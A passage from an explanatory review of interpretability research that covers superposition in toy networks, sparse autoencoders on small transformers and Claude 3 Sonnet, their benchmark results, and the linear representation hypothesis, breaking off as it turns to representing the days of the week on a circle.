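where Iᵢ is the concept's importance, or how much an error on it costs. If training makes Wᵢ about one unit long, the network represents the concept. If it shrinks Wᵢ to nearly zero, the network has dropped it.

Suppose only concept i is on, at strength 1. The reading for another concept j should be 0, but before the bias is added it is Wⱼ · Wᵢ. Elhage and colleagues call this interference. Without the ReLU, both positive and negative interference add to the error, so the network does best by giving the m most important concepts perpendicular directions and dropping the rest. With the ReLU, a negative reading becomes 0, so negative interference adds no error as long as only one concept is on. A negative bias can remove small positive interference too.

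*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works through the simplest case, in which two concepts, each either 0 or 1, share one dimension. The network gives them the directions 1 and −1, so h is 1 when only the first concept is on and −1 when only the second is on. When both are on, they cancel to give h = 0, and the network misses both. It gets every other case right. If each concept is on with probability p, independently of the other, the average squared error is 2p². A network that stored only the first concept and always output 0 for the second would have an error of p. With p = 0.1, the error is 0.02 when the concepts share the dimension and 0.1 when only the first is stored.

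The nonlinear readout is essential. The best linear readout explains only half the variance of each concept, however rare the concepts are, so a linear probe can do badly on a concept that the network stores and can recover almost perfectly.

### Five concepts in a pentagon

Elhage and colleagues trained networks with five concepts and two dimensions. When every concept was on in every input, the network gave the two most important ones perpendicular directions and dropped the other three. When each concept was off in 80% of inputs, the network arranged four of them as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it arranged all five in a pentagon.

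Neighbouring directions in a regular pentagon are 72 degrees apart. If each has length 1, the dot product is 0.31 for neighbours and −0.81 for the rest. Here are the readings with a bias of −0.31:

| Concept | Only 1 on: before bias | Only 1 on: output | 1 and 3 on: before bias | 1 and 3 on: output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.69 | 0.19 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.31 | 0 | 0.62 | 0.31 |
| 3 | −0.81 | 0 | 0.19 | 0 |
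| 4 | −0.81 | 0 | −0.50 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.31 | 0 | −0.50 | 0 |

When concept 1 is on, the bias and the ReLU set every other output to 0, but they also reduce concept 1's output from 1 to 0.69. The network can restore it to 1 by making all the directions about 1.2 units long and the bias about −0.45. A concept at half strength would then come out as 0.28 instead of 0.5. The trained networks did lengthen their directions somewhat for this reason.

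When concepts 1 and 3 are on together, the network outputs concept 2, which is off, and neither 1 nor 3. This happens because the directions of 1 and 3 lie on either side of 2's, so their sum points exactly along it. The network handles neighbouring concepts correctly. When 1 and 2 are on together, each reads 1.31, and after the bias the output is 1 for both and 0 for the rest. But half of the ten possible pairs aren't neighbours. If all five concepts are on equally, their directions cancel and h is (0, 0), the same as when nothing is on, so no readout could distinguish the two cases.

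So the pentagon is only worthwhile if concepts rarely occur together. If each of the five concepts is on in half of all inputs, 84% of the inputs with at least one concept on have two or more. That share falls to 10% if each is on in 5% of inputs, and to 2% if each is on in 1%. A network that drops three of the concepts makes an error every time one of those three is on. As the probability p that a concept is on gets smaller, the errors from dropping concepts shrink in proportion to p, while the errors from two being on together shrink faster, in proportion to p².

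Elhage and colleagues also found that concepts which tend to occur together get perpendicular directions if there is room, and neighbouring ones if there isn't. Concepts that never occur together tend to get opposite directions. This is because, as the arithmetic of the pentagon shows, two concepts can be active together without confusion if their directions are neighbouring, but not if they are opposite.

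### Nearly perpendicular directions

Five directions arranged as a pentagon in two dimensions overlap a lot. A space with more dimensions can hold far more directions, with far less overlap between any two.

Two random directions in a space with m dimensions each have m weights of typical size 1/√m, so their dot product is a sum of m products of typical size 1/m. Some products are positive and some are negative, so they mostly cancel, and the total is typically about 1/√m, or 0.1 in 100 dimensions and 0.01 in 10,000.

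As the number of dimensions m grows, two random directions become extremely unlikely to have a large dot product. A space with 4,096 dimensions has at most 4,096 exactly perpendicular directions, but 25,000 directions picked at random will usually include no pair with a dot product beyond ±0.1. With twice as many dimensions, the same is true of hundreds of millions of random directions. The number grows exponentially with m.

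When k other concepts are on at once in m dimensions, their random overlaps still add up to interference of about √(k/m). In 10,000 dimensions, 100 other concepts contribute about 0.1, which a bias can remove, but 10,000 of them contribute about 1, as much as the concept itself. The number of dimensions therefore mainly limits how many concepts can be on together, rather than how many there are in total. Shi and colleagues cite a proof that if one linear readout has to work for every combination of k concepts, the number of dimensions has to grow almost as fast as k².

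*Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (Black, Sharkey and colleagues, 2022) points out that superposition is a problem for directions as well as for neurons. When only concept 1 is on, the value along concept 2's direction is still 0.31, so the direction by itself has more than one meaning. The threshold removes this interference, but only for activations of the usual size. If concept 1 had a strength of 2, the value along concept 2's direction would be 0.62, and the bias of −0.31 would not fully cancel it. Black and colleagues saw something similar in an image classifier. When they scaled up one layer's activations for a photograph of a cougar without changing their direction, the classifier's answer changed to "cheetah".

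### Adding a nonlinearity to the hidden layer

Nothing so far involves neurons in the strict sense. Rotating the pentagon leaves every dot product unchanged, so the network works equally well at any angle, like word2vec. To study neurons, Elhage and colleagues applied a ReLU to the hidden layer too:

h = ReLU(Wx)

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

They used ten concepts and five neurons, with each concept 75% as important as the one before. At each level of sparsity, they trained 1,000 networks and kept the best.

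| How often each concept is on | Neurons with one concept | Mixed neurons | Concepts represented |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of inputs or more | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| about 20–50% | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| 15% | 2 | 3 | 7 |
| 12% | 1 | 4 | 7 |
| 5–8% | 0 | 5 | 8 |
| 4% or less | 0 | 5 | 10 |

When concepts are common, each represented concept has its own neuron. As they get rarer, the network represents more of them, and the less important ones are the first to share neurons.

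In the second row, two neurons hold three concepts. In simplified form, the weights from these concepts to the two neurons are (1, 1), (1, −1) and (−1, 1). After the ReLU, the activations are (1, 1), (1, 0) and (0, 1), so each concept has its own pattern. The first neuron is on for two of the three concepts, so its activation alone can't distinguish those two. In the last row, each concept has its own pair of neurons, and five neurons form exactly ten pairs. Each concept still has weights to only two neurons, whereas a random direction would involve all five.

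This network has an odd weakness. Its hidden ReLU is only an obstacle, because copying the input doesn't require one. If Elhage and colleagues gave the hidden neurons biases, training made them all positive, which kept the sums above zero so that the ReLU changed nothing. They therefore also tried a task that does need it, computing the absolute value of each input, which could now be negative:

|x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

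This takes two neurons per concept, so without sharing, 40 neurons can handle only 20 concepts. Elhage and colleagues gave the network 100 concepts. When each concept was on in at least 30% of inputs, every neuron served one concept. At 10%, a few neurons were slightly mixed, and at 3%, a small number were heavily mixed and served the less important concepts. At 0.1%, all the neurons were heavily mixed.

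They also traced how some of the shared neurons work. In a simplified version, a neuron has input weights of 2 for concept A and −½ for concept B, and output weights of ½ for A and 2 for B. If B is −1 and A is 0, the neuron's activation is ½. It correctly adds 1 to B's output and wrongly adds ¼ to A's. If A is 1 and B is 0, the activation is 2. The neuron correctly adds 1 to A's output but wrongly adds 4 to B's. A second neuron subtracts heavily from B's output whenever A is positive, and the final ReLU turns the negative total into 0. The network can therefore compute with shared neurons, but it misses B when A is also on.

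Many of the mixed neurons had a large weight for one concept and small weights for others. Someone who looked only at such a neuron's strongest activations would think it had one meaning. People have often made this mistake with neurons in language models.

Elhage and colleagues thought sparsity might also explain why InceptionV1 has more mixed neurons in its later layers, which detect more specific and rarer things, such as floppy ears rather than edges. Cammarata's retrained network is evidence against this. Its last layer was almost entirely readable, although it learned from the same photographs, in which floppy ears were just as rare.

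### Mixed neurons without superposition

A network can also have mixed neurons when it has at least as many neurons as concepts. Rotating perpendicular directions is enough to mix every neuron, as with the word vectors. Shi and colleagues describe another cause, which Lecomte and colleagues (2024) found in toy networks of this kind. The random starting weights sometimes favor the same neuron for several concepts. Noise, or a penalty that encourages the network to use few neurons at a time, can then keep those concepts on that neuron. Nobody has measured how much each cause contributes in a trained model.

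If chance partly determines which concepts share a neuron, networks with different starting weights should combine different concepts in their neurons. Longon, Klindt and Khosla (2025), in *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment*, trained pairs of toy networks with 8, 16 or 32 neurons on the same 64 concepts. They compared the neurons' weights for the concepts that both networks in a pair represented, and almost no neuron had a counterpart in the other network with a correlation above 0.5.

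This helps explain why Brown and colleagues found so little agreement between the neurons of separately trained image classifiers. Suppose one network has a neuron for a single concept, and the closest neuron in the other mixes that concept equally with two more. The two neurons correlate at only 1/√3, or about 0.58, even if both networks represent all three concepts perfectly. When Longon and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to separate the concepts, the toy networks with 16 and 32 neurons matched much better, though those with 8 did not. Matching improved similarly in the deeper layers of image classifiers.

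### SoLU

One way to get clearer neurons is to make it costly for a network to spread a concept over several of them. In 2022, researchers at Anthropic tried this in language models by replacing the usual nonlinear function in the MLP layers with the softmax linear unit, or SoLU. It multiplies the sum aᵢ going into a neuron by a share that depends on all the other neurons in the layer:

SoLU(aᵢ) = aᵢ × exp(aᵢ) ÷ (the sum of exp(aₖ) over every neuron k)

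In a layer of four neurons, sums of (4, 0, 0, 0) become about (3.8, 0, 0, 0), so a concept on one neuron is almost unchanged. Sums of (2, 2, 2, 2) form a vector of the same length, but they become (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5), which is a quarter as long.

To see whether the neurons were easier to understand, some of the researchers looked at passages of text that strongly activated each of 600 neurons, without knowing which model a neuron came from. The models came in five sizes, the largest with 50 billion parameters. The researchers quickly found a clear explanation for 60% of the SoLU neurons and 35% of the ordinary ones. Looking at strong activations can make a neuron seem clearer than it is, but this applies to both kinds of model, so the difference is more informative than either percentage.

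SoLU alone made a model perform like an ordinary one that was 30–50% smaller. This would be expected if superposition lets a network perform like a larger one, though a new nonlinear function could also make a model worse for other reasons. The researchers recovered the performance by adding a LayerNorm step after SoLU. But this step rescales the activations, so when no single neuron stands out, it can make the small activations of a spread-out concept large again. The researchers suspected that the model now had some concepts on clear neurons and others in these small activations, where they were even harder to find than before. Someone who studied only the clear neurons could wrongly believe they understood the whole layer.

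### Comparing the theory with trained models

Superposition is much harder to demonstrate in a trained language model, because no one knows all its concepts. The neurons that Gurnee and colleagues found for compound words such as "social security" are often cited as an example. But Shi and colleagues point out that this work didn't show that the layer holds more concepts than neurons. It also didn't rule out that the phrases are combinations of finer concepts.

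*Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) notes that language models represent more than 50,000 tokens in a residual stream of at most a few thousand dimensions, so the tokens' directions can't all be perpendicular. The overlap between two random directions in m dimensions, measured by their squared dot product, averages 1/m. If overlap limits a model, the part of its error that depends on width should therefore halve when the width doubles. In open language models, this error was proportional to the width to the power −0.91, close to the predicted −1. Shi and colleagues caution that the comparison treats each token as a concept and examines only the last step, where the model turns the stream into a prediction. In toy networks, *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) found that error falls in this way only above a critical width, where the network represents every concept. Below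 that width, the network drops some concepts, and width has a weaker effect on error.

Another prediction is that parts of a model will be connected even when they have nothing to do with each other. In the pentagon, a neuron that detects concept 2 also receives 0.31 from anything that writes concept 1 to the stream. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, call such connections interference weights if they are irrelevant or harmful to what the model does. Anthropic researchers had earlier seen many connections in Claude 3.5 Haiku that went unused over millions of tokens, because the features they linked were never active together. They suggested that these were interference weights, but had no further evidence. Turner and colleagues therefore trained a one-layer transformer in which they could measure how much a connection changes the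 output and whether the change helps.

MLP neurons may differ from the residual stream because they compute new concepts instead of only storing existing ones. Shi and colleagues describe a proof by Adler and Shavit (2024) for tasks such as detecting that two particular concepts are both active. A network with a fixed number of layers, each with m neurons, can compute at most roughly m² such outputs if it has to be able to learn any task of this kind, although it could store exponentially many. Because m² is still far more than m, the proof allows extensive superposition among neurons.

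Shi and colleagues recount a dispute about whether training uses that room. Braun and colleagues (2025) trained a network with 50 neurons to apply ReLU to each of 100 concepts. It did better than a network that handles 50 perfectly and ignores the rest, which suggested that concepts were sharing neurons. Bhagat and colleagues (2026) showed that the set-up had accidentally mixed the concepts' values in the target, and that the advantage disappeared without this mixing. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) then trained networks on the clean task. When training minimised the squared error, the network handled half the concepts and dropped the others. When it minimised the fourth power of the error, which penalises large errors much more heavily, the network handled all 100, though its outputs were about 19% too weak on average. This network used 5 to 7 neurons for each concept and each neuron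 for 10 to 12 concepts. So sharing depends on how training penalises errors as well as on how rare the concepts are. Language models are trained on a different kind of error, so it isn't clear which result applies to them.

Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, argues that well-trained transformers have something like superposition in the residual stream but not among their MLP neurons, because the stream needs compression much more. Linsefors also argues that superposition in both places would cause too much interference, and that correcting it would probably use more resources than the superposition saved. As evidence, Linsefors cites a Goodfire method that splits a model's weights into components and found fewer active components in the MLP layers than there are neurons. This evidence depends on the method not missing components or merging several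 into one.

In the toy networks, a mixed neuron adds to the outputs for several concepts whenever it is active, and other neurons or the biases have to cancel what it adds to the wrong ones. Shone and Dunlap looked for neurons in language models that contribute two unrelated concepts at once, and found this in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled. If these models mixed concepts as heavily as the toy networks do when concepts are very rare, the share should be much higher. The comparison is rough, though, because a method that picks out a neuron's main contributions could miss weaker ones.

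## A one-layer transformer: its neurons against learned directions

The researchers who built the SoLU models hoped to give each concept its own neuron. By 2023, a team at Anthropic had concluded that this approach would not work for language models. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) reports that the team even trained models in which only one neuron could be active at a time. That rules out superposition, but the neurons still had several meanings.

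They explain this with a single neuron that is either on or off. Suppose a text can be in one of four equally common contexts, each with its own next word. If the neuron is on only in the first context, the model predicts that word perfectly but has to guess among three words in the other contexts. Its average error, the negative logarithm of the probability it gives the right word, is ¾ × ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron is on in the first two contexts, the model always has to guess between two words, and the error is ln 2, or about 0.69. The model therefore predicts text better when the neuron responds to two contexts than when it responds to only one.

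Bricken and colleagues left the model unchanged and trained a second network, a sparse autoencoder (SAE), to find directions in the neurons' activations.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE has two layers. The encoder turns the model's activation vector x into a list of feature activations, usually a much longer list than x. The decoder then tries to rebuild x from that list:

fᵢ = ReLU(eᵢ · (x − b) + cᵢ)

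x′ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Each feature i has encoder weights eᵢ, a bias cᵢ and a direction dᵢ of length 1. The vector b is a baseline that is the same for every input. Training adjusts all of these to minimise the average, over many activation vectors, of

L = |x − x′|² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + …)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, which pushes most feature activations to zero, and λ sets its weight. The directions need a fixed length because training could otherwise lower the penalty by shrinking the activations and lengthening the directions to compensate.

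Suppose a layer has two neurons and the SAE has three directions, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), with a baseline of zero. The SAE can rebuild the activation vector (3, 4) perfectly by setting the first two features to 3 and 4, for a penalty of 7λ, or by setting the third feature to 5 and the others to 0, for a penalty of 5λ. Training therefore favours the third feature. The first feature's encoder weights could be (1, −0.75), which keep it off for (3, 4), since 3 − 3 = 0, but set it to 3 for (3, 0). A feature's encoder weights can therefore differ from its direction.

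Even if the layer represented two separate concepts, one on each neuron, the penalty would still favour the diagonal direction whenever the two often occurred together in these proportions. In a ReLU layer, an SAE could always rebuild the activations perfectly by copying each neuron into its own feature. When training finds other directions instead, this shows that they give a sparser description, but it doesn't quite show that the network uses them.

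### 512 neurons and 4,096 features

Bricken and colleagues studied a one-layer transformer whose MLP had 512 ReLU neurons. One neuron responded to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. The researchers trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 features on 8 billion activation vectors from this MLP, and mainly examined one with 4,096 features.

One member of the team compared features with neurons by rating examples from both without knowing which were which. The examples covered the whole range of activations, not just the strongest. The score reflected how confident the rater was in an explanation, how specific the explanation was, and how well it fitted both the examples and the tokens that the feature or neuron made more likely.

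The median neuron scored 0, meaning the rater couldn't suggest what it stood for. The median feature scored 12, and the team considered any score above 8 quite interpretable. The sample was small, with 412 activation ranges from 162 features and neurons, but the difference was very large.

They also used Anthropic's model Claude to explain features and neurons from examples, then predict their activations on new text. Its predictions were significantly better for features. In another test, Claude used the same explanations to judge which tokens a feature or neuron would make more likely. It was right 74% of the time for features and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for guessing. This second test is especially useful because the SAE was trained only on the activations, not on their effects on the model's predictions, so a feature that merely described a pattern in the text would not be expected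 to pass.

### A feature for Arabic script

One of the 4,096 features responds to Arabic script, which makes up 0.13% of the training text. Arabic script accounts for 81% of the tokens that activate the feature and 98% of those that activate it strongly. Bricken and colleagues found that the model became worse at predicting Arabic characters when they removed the feature's contribution. When they held the feature at its maximum, the model wrote Arabic characters after a list of numbers.

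Someone who examined only the neurons would almost certainly have missed this feature. Arabic appeared only once in all the neurons' lists of 20 strongest examples. The feature's direction has a weight of at least 0.1 in magnitude on 27 neurons, and the three largest weights are negative. It is much more spread out than the few-neuron combinations that Gurnee and colleagues found for compound words.

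The neuron that correlated best with the feature responded to several languages other than English. It would be a poor Arabic detector because Arabic was a tiny part of what activated it, even if those languages together count as a single broad concept.

A second transformer, trained from different random starting weights, had a very similar Arabic feature, with a correlation of 0.91. Across all features, the median correlation with the best match in the other model was 0.72, compared with 0.46 for neurons. Some of this advantage comes from having 4,096 possible matches instead of 512. Even so, the higher correlation suggests that many SAE features reflect something both models learned.

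### Claude 3 Sonnet

A one-layer transformer is a very weak language model, so it was unclear whether the method would work on a commercial model. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features on the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet.

Many of the features were much more abstract than those in the small model. One responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and to photographs of it, although the SAE was trained only on text. When the researchers held this feature at ten times its usual maximum, the model described itself as the bridge. Another feature responded to many kinds of mistakes in code, such as misspelled variable names and division by zero, but not to spelling mistakes in English.

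The residual stream's axes aren't neurons in the usual sense, so Templeton and colleagues compared the features with the MLP neurons in all earlier layers. For 82% of the features they sampled from the smallest SAE, even the best-matching neuron had a correlation of 0.3 or less. They also used a newer Claude model to explain 100 random features and 100 random neurons and predict their activations. On average, the features were significantly easier to explain than the neurons.

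A neuron with a clear meaning can still have a low correlation with a feature. Suppose a neuron responds equally to twelve equally rare kinds of landmark, and a feature responds to only one of them. Their correlation is about 1/√12, or 0.29. This probably doesn't explain the low correlations for most features, though, because the researchers looked at some of the best-matching neurons and found almost no resemblance in meaning. The comparison is also between different parts of the model, since a feature in the stream can combine the outputs of many earlier layers, while each neuron belongs to one.

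These two papers persuaded many researchers to work with learned directions. Like neurons, the features of an SAE form a finite list that researchers can check one by one, and the features were easier to understand than the neurons. The same method worked on a tiny model and a commercial one, and changing a feature changed the model's behaviour in the expected way.

### Feature splitting

The list of neurons is fixed once the model is trained, but the list of SAE features depends on the size of the SAE. Bricken and colleagues found that the SAE with 512 features had one feature for base64, a way of writing computer data as letters, digits and a few symbols. The one with 4,096 features had three. One responded mostly to letters in base64, another mostly to digits, and the third to base64 that encodes ordinary text. The SAE with 16,384 features had many more.

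They call this feature splitting, and it can reveal distinctions that people might not think to look for. One example is the distinction between letters and digits, which helps predict the next token. The model's tokenizer normally joins neighbouring digits into one token, so a digit on its own is unlikely to be followed by another. But splitting also makes it hard to say how many concepts the layer contains. One of the larger SAEs had more than a hundred features that mainly responded to the word "the" in different contexts.

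Bricken and colleagues suggest that there is an ideal set of features, many of them in tight clusters, and that a small SAE has to summarise each cluster with one direction. If so, the coarse and fine features are both useful descriptions. But features from a small SAE can merge as well as split in a larger one, so a researcher can't simply treat the larger SAE's features as parts of the smaller one's. There may also be no ideal set, and each SAE may divide a continuous range of activations in its own way.

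### What the reconstruction leaves out

An SAE only approximately reconstructs the activations. To measure how much this matters, researchers replace the activations with the SAE's reconstruction and see how much worse the model predicts text. Bricken and colleagues compared this increase in prediction error with the increase from setting all the MLP's activations to zero. By this measure, the SAE with 4,096 features recovered 79% of what the layer contributes. For example, if zeroing the activations raised the error from 3 to 4, using this SAE's reconstruction would raise it to 3.21. The largest SAE, with 131,072 features, recovered 94.5%.

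The neurons have no reconstruction error, since together they are the layer's activations. An explanation based on SAE features is easier to read but leaves out part of the activations, and that part could matter for the behaviour being explained. Bricken and colleagues expect the missing part to contain many rare features, so that each further improvement requires more features than the last.

The sparsity penalty causes some of the error by itself. In the example with the vector (3, 4), the loss with only the third feature on is (5 − f)² + λf. If λ is 1, this is lowest when f is 4.5, so the SAE underestimates the concept's strength even though its direction is exactly right.

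For Claude 3 Sonnet, the SAE reconstructions captured at least 65% of the variance of the activations. Making an SAE larger doesn't necessarily capture the rest. In the SAE with 34 million features, about 65% were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens.

### Readable features in random networks

To test whether readable features depend on what a model has learned, Bricken and colleagues shuffled the weights of their transformer and trained an SAE on the result. The SAE found many features that responded to a single token, such as "span" or "file". Others responded to seemingly arbitrary parts of contexts such as computer code, and the researchers could not find convincing explanations for them.

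In larger models, the difference between features from trained and random models is harder to see. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on the residual streams of Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on versions of the same models with random weights. A language model wrote an explanation for each of 100 features per SAE, then used the explanation to judge whether the tokens highlighted in a text had activated the feature. In many settings, features from the random models scored about as well as those from the trained ones. The gap was larger in the smaller models, which fits what Bricken and colleagues found.

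Even in a random transformer, each token usually starts with its own fixed vector, and a trace of it remains in the residual stream. So an SAE can find a direction for the token "file", and "responds to the word file" is an excellent explanation of that direction. When Heap and colleagues gave each token a new random vector every time it appeared, the scores fell to about chance.

A high average readability score isn't evidence that an SAE has found anything the model learned, but the features of the trained and random models did differ. In the trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider variety of tokens, as one would expect of more abstract concepts, while in the random models they stayed tied to one or a few tokens.

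The result is a good reason to discount automated readability scores as evidence for SAEs, including the scores for Claude 3 Sonnet. It weakens the evidence from experiments that change features much less, because it doesn't explain why removing the Arabic feature specifically harms predictions of Arabic, or why holding the bridge feature at a high value makes a model talk about the bridge.

### Correct directions that SAEs miss

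Concepts could be directions even if SAEs often find the wrong ones. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested SAEs on artificial data built from known directions. They chose 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and made each activation vector by adding about 20 of them at various strengths. Some directions appeared much more often than others. They then trained four types of SAE, each with 3,200 features, the same as the number of directions.

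All four captured about 71% of the variance, but three found only 7–9% of the true directions and the best found 43%. Almost all the directions they found were among the most common. Good reconstruction is therefore poor evidence that an SAE has found the right directions.

The test was difficult because, with 20 directions active in 100 dimensions, interference is typically about √(20/100), or 0.45, times the strength of a concept. Even an SAE with the right directions would often misread the concepts. Real models have many more dimensions. But the test's concepts were fixed directions with independent strengths, which should help an SAE, and nobody knows whether concepts in real models are like that.

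Korznikov and colleagues also trained SAEs on language models while keeping some of the SAEs' own weights random. On Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, these SAEs scored close to fully trained ones: 0.87 against 0.90 for readability, 0.69 against 0.72 for probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing specific facts. But the SAE could have learned a lot under one of the restrictions, which let each direction move as long as its cosine with its random starting point stayed at 0.8 or above. A direction that meets this condition can still have a cosine of 0.6 with a real concept, far more than a random direction would have in a space with over 2,000 dimensions.

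### SAE features on benchmarks

In 2025, several groups tested whether SAE features are better than simpler alternatives for practical tasks. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* tested concept detection on 113 yes-or-no tasks. For each task, it compared several kinds of probe and kept the one that did best on validation data. When SAE probes were added to the options, they did best on validation data in only 14 tasks, and average performance on new data fell slightly.

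They had expected SAEs to help more when training data was poor, because a probe given only a short list of meaningful features should be less likely to learn accidental patterns. But on average SAEs did not help when there were few examples, very unequal numbers of positive and negative examples, or some deliberately wrong labels. SAE probes often did worse than ordinary ones when the test texts differed from the training texts, for example by being in another language.

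These results count against the directions that SAEs provide, or small sets of them, but not against directions in general, because an ordinary linear probe also uses a direction.

*MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), tested whether a method can find the part of a model's activations that holds a particular piece of information. For example, adding 17 and 25 involves carrying a one, while adding 30 and 47 doesn't. If a method has found where the model represents the carry, replacing that part of the activations for 17 + 25 with the same part from 30 + 47 should change the answer from 42 to 32.

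The benchmark compared several ways of choosing what to replace. Distributed alignment search, which Tigges and colleagues also used for sentiment, learns new directions from labelled examples. The other methods use the same examples only to select from an existing list, such as the plain axes or the features of an SAE. These are some of the percentages of replacements that had the expected effect, averaged over layers:

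| Information (model) | Directions learned from labels | Plain axes | SAE features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continent of a city (Gemma 2 2B) | 75 | 66 | 64 |
| Continent of a city (Llama 3.1 8B) | 75 | 68 | 64 |
| Position of the right answer to a science question (Gemma 2 2B) | 76 | 63 | 54 |
| Position of the right answer to a science question (Llama 3.1 8B) | 74 | 69 | 55 |
| Carried one (Gemma 2 2B) | 31 | 33 | 32 |
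| Carried one (Llama 3.1 8B) | 54 | 47 | 38 |

Mueller and colleagues concluded that directions are generally better than axes, but that SAE features are not. The failure to find the carried one in Gemma may only mean that the model doesn't add this way. They call the plain axes "neurons", but these are axes of the residual stream, not of an MLP's hidden layer, so the benchmark doesn't show how SAE features compare with MLP neurons. If anything, this makes the result worse for SAEs, because the residual stream's axes match linguistic properties only slightly better than random ones do.

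The most discouraging results came from *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), which tested both detecting concepts and steering with them. It took 500 concepts for each of four layers across two Gemma models from the automatically written labels of SAE features. For each concept, a language model wrote examples with and without it. The simplest method was to subtract the average activation on the examples without the concept from the average on those with it, as Tigges and colleagues did for sentiment.

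For detection, Wu and colleagues scored each method by AUC, as Shabalin and Piotrowski did. The difference of averages scored 0.942 and the SAE feature with the matching label scored 0.695. But when they ignored the labels and used the examples to choose the best feature, the SAE's score rose to 0.917. So for most concepts, the SAE contained a good direction for detection, but the feature with the matching label was a different one. The detection task was also fairly easy, since a classifier that only counted words scored 0.914.

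For steering, another language model judged whether the response included the concept, followed the user's instruction and was fluent. The combined score ranged from 0 to 2. Asking for the concept in the prompt scored 0.894, the difference of averages 0.239 and the SAE 0.165. Choosing features by how well they detected the concept lowered the SAE's score to 0.157. A direction that Wu and colleagues trained for both tasks reached 0.543, so the SAE's low score isn't due to a limit on steering with single directions.

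Wu and colleagues partly blamed the labels for the SAE's poor results. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, followed this up with posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites whose users tag posts by topic. They matched features in Gemma 2 9B to tags based on when the features were active, and chose a separate steering strength for each feature. Prompting still worked better than steering with these features, but on several sites the steering scored about as well as LoRA, a common fine-tuning method, had in AxBench.

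This is good evidence that some SAE features are much better for steering than AxBench suggested. But Jørgensen and Hansen tested only the 50 best matches between features and tags that passed their other checks, whereas AxBench started with a sample of concepts and tested each method on them. They also took the LoRA score from AxBench instead of repeating the fine-tuning on the new topics. Those topics seem to have been easier, because prompting scores rose too.

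## Days of the week and steering vectors: where one direction falls short

The poor benchmark scores of SAEs are only weak evidence against the linear representation hypothesis. Researchers have also tested the hypothesis more directly, and some results don't fit its simplest form, in which every concept has one direction.

### Addition and scaling

*Toy Models of Superposition* defines a linear representation as a sum of directions, each multiplied by its concept's strength. Chris Olah, who worked on the paper, wrote in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) that this definition mixes up the claim that each concept takes up a single dimension with the claim that concepts behave linearly in the mathematical sense.

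Olah calls the first property "composition as addition". A network represents several concepts at once by adding their vectors, so it represents informal feedback as the vector for "feedback" plus the vector for "informal". The second is "intensity as scaling". The length of a concept's vector represents the concept's strength, or perhaps the model's confidence in it. The Monday vector should be shorter when a text probably refers to Monday than when it clearly does.

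Olah cares much more about these two properties than about the number of dimensions. Most existing methods need only small changes if some concepts take several dimensions, but if addition or scaling fails, researchers have to rethink basic questions, such as how to interpret a network's weights.

People also use the hypothesis to mean either a weak claim, that some concepts are directions, or a strong one, that all of them are. Sentiment supports the weak claim. A single clear counterexample would refute the strong claim. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025) reports that steering works better when a model's activations for positive and negative examples of a behaviour are further apart. It also suggests that steering is unreliable for behaviours with no coherent direction, which would fit the weak claim but not the strong one. According to *A Survey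 on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026), a substantial share of papers test neither claim and assume linearity to justify using probes, SAEs or steering vectors.

### Separate directions for reading and changing a concept

*The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) made the hypothesis precise for the last step of a language model. At that step the model has one vector, λ, for the text so far and a vector γ for each word it could write next. The probability of a word is proportional to exp(λ · γ).

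They define a concept by pairs of words that differ only in that concept, such as "king" and "queen" or "man" and "woman" for gender. Gender has a direction if the differences γ_queen − γ_king, γ_woman − γ_man and so on all point the same way, whatever their lengths. The formula for the probabilities then gives

log (P(queen) ÷ P(king)) = λ · (γ_queen − γ_king)

A linear probe can therefore read from λ, along this one direction, how strongly the model favours the female word in any such pair.

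A vector added to λ to change the gender of the next word should not change other concepts, such as whether the word is English or French. Suppose the gender direction is (1, 0) and the direction from English to French is (0.6, 0.8). Adding (1, 0) to λ favours female words, but it also favours French ones, since 1 × 0.6 + 0 × 0.8 = 0.6. Adding (0.8, −0.6) favours female words almost as much and has no effect on the language, since 0.8 × 0.6 − 0.6 × 0.8 = 0. The direction for changing gender therefore differs from the direction for reading it. A similar difference may explain why the sentiment directions that Tigges and colleagues found varied so much in how well they controlled the model.

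Park and colleagues prove that the two directions coincide if angles are measured so that independently variable concepts, such as gender and language, are perpendicular. They can choose this measure because, as with word2vec, stretching one set of vectors and compensating in the other doesn't change the predictions. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) concludes that there is a family of linear representation hypotheses, which differ in which representations they treat as the same.

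Park and colleagues found directions for a variety of concepts in LLaMA-2, but they considered only concepts with two values, such as male and female.

### Seven days on a circle

The days of the week form a cycle of seven. If a model represented the day along a single direction, and moving to the next day always added the same amount d, seven steps would have to return to the starting value. Then 7d = 0, so d = 0 and all the days would have the same value. Placing the days at 1 to 7 gives them different values, but puts Sunday six steps from Monday, although they are neighbours.

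Two dimensions are enough if the days lie evenly around a circle:

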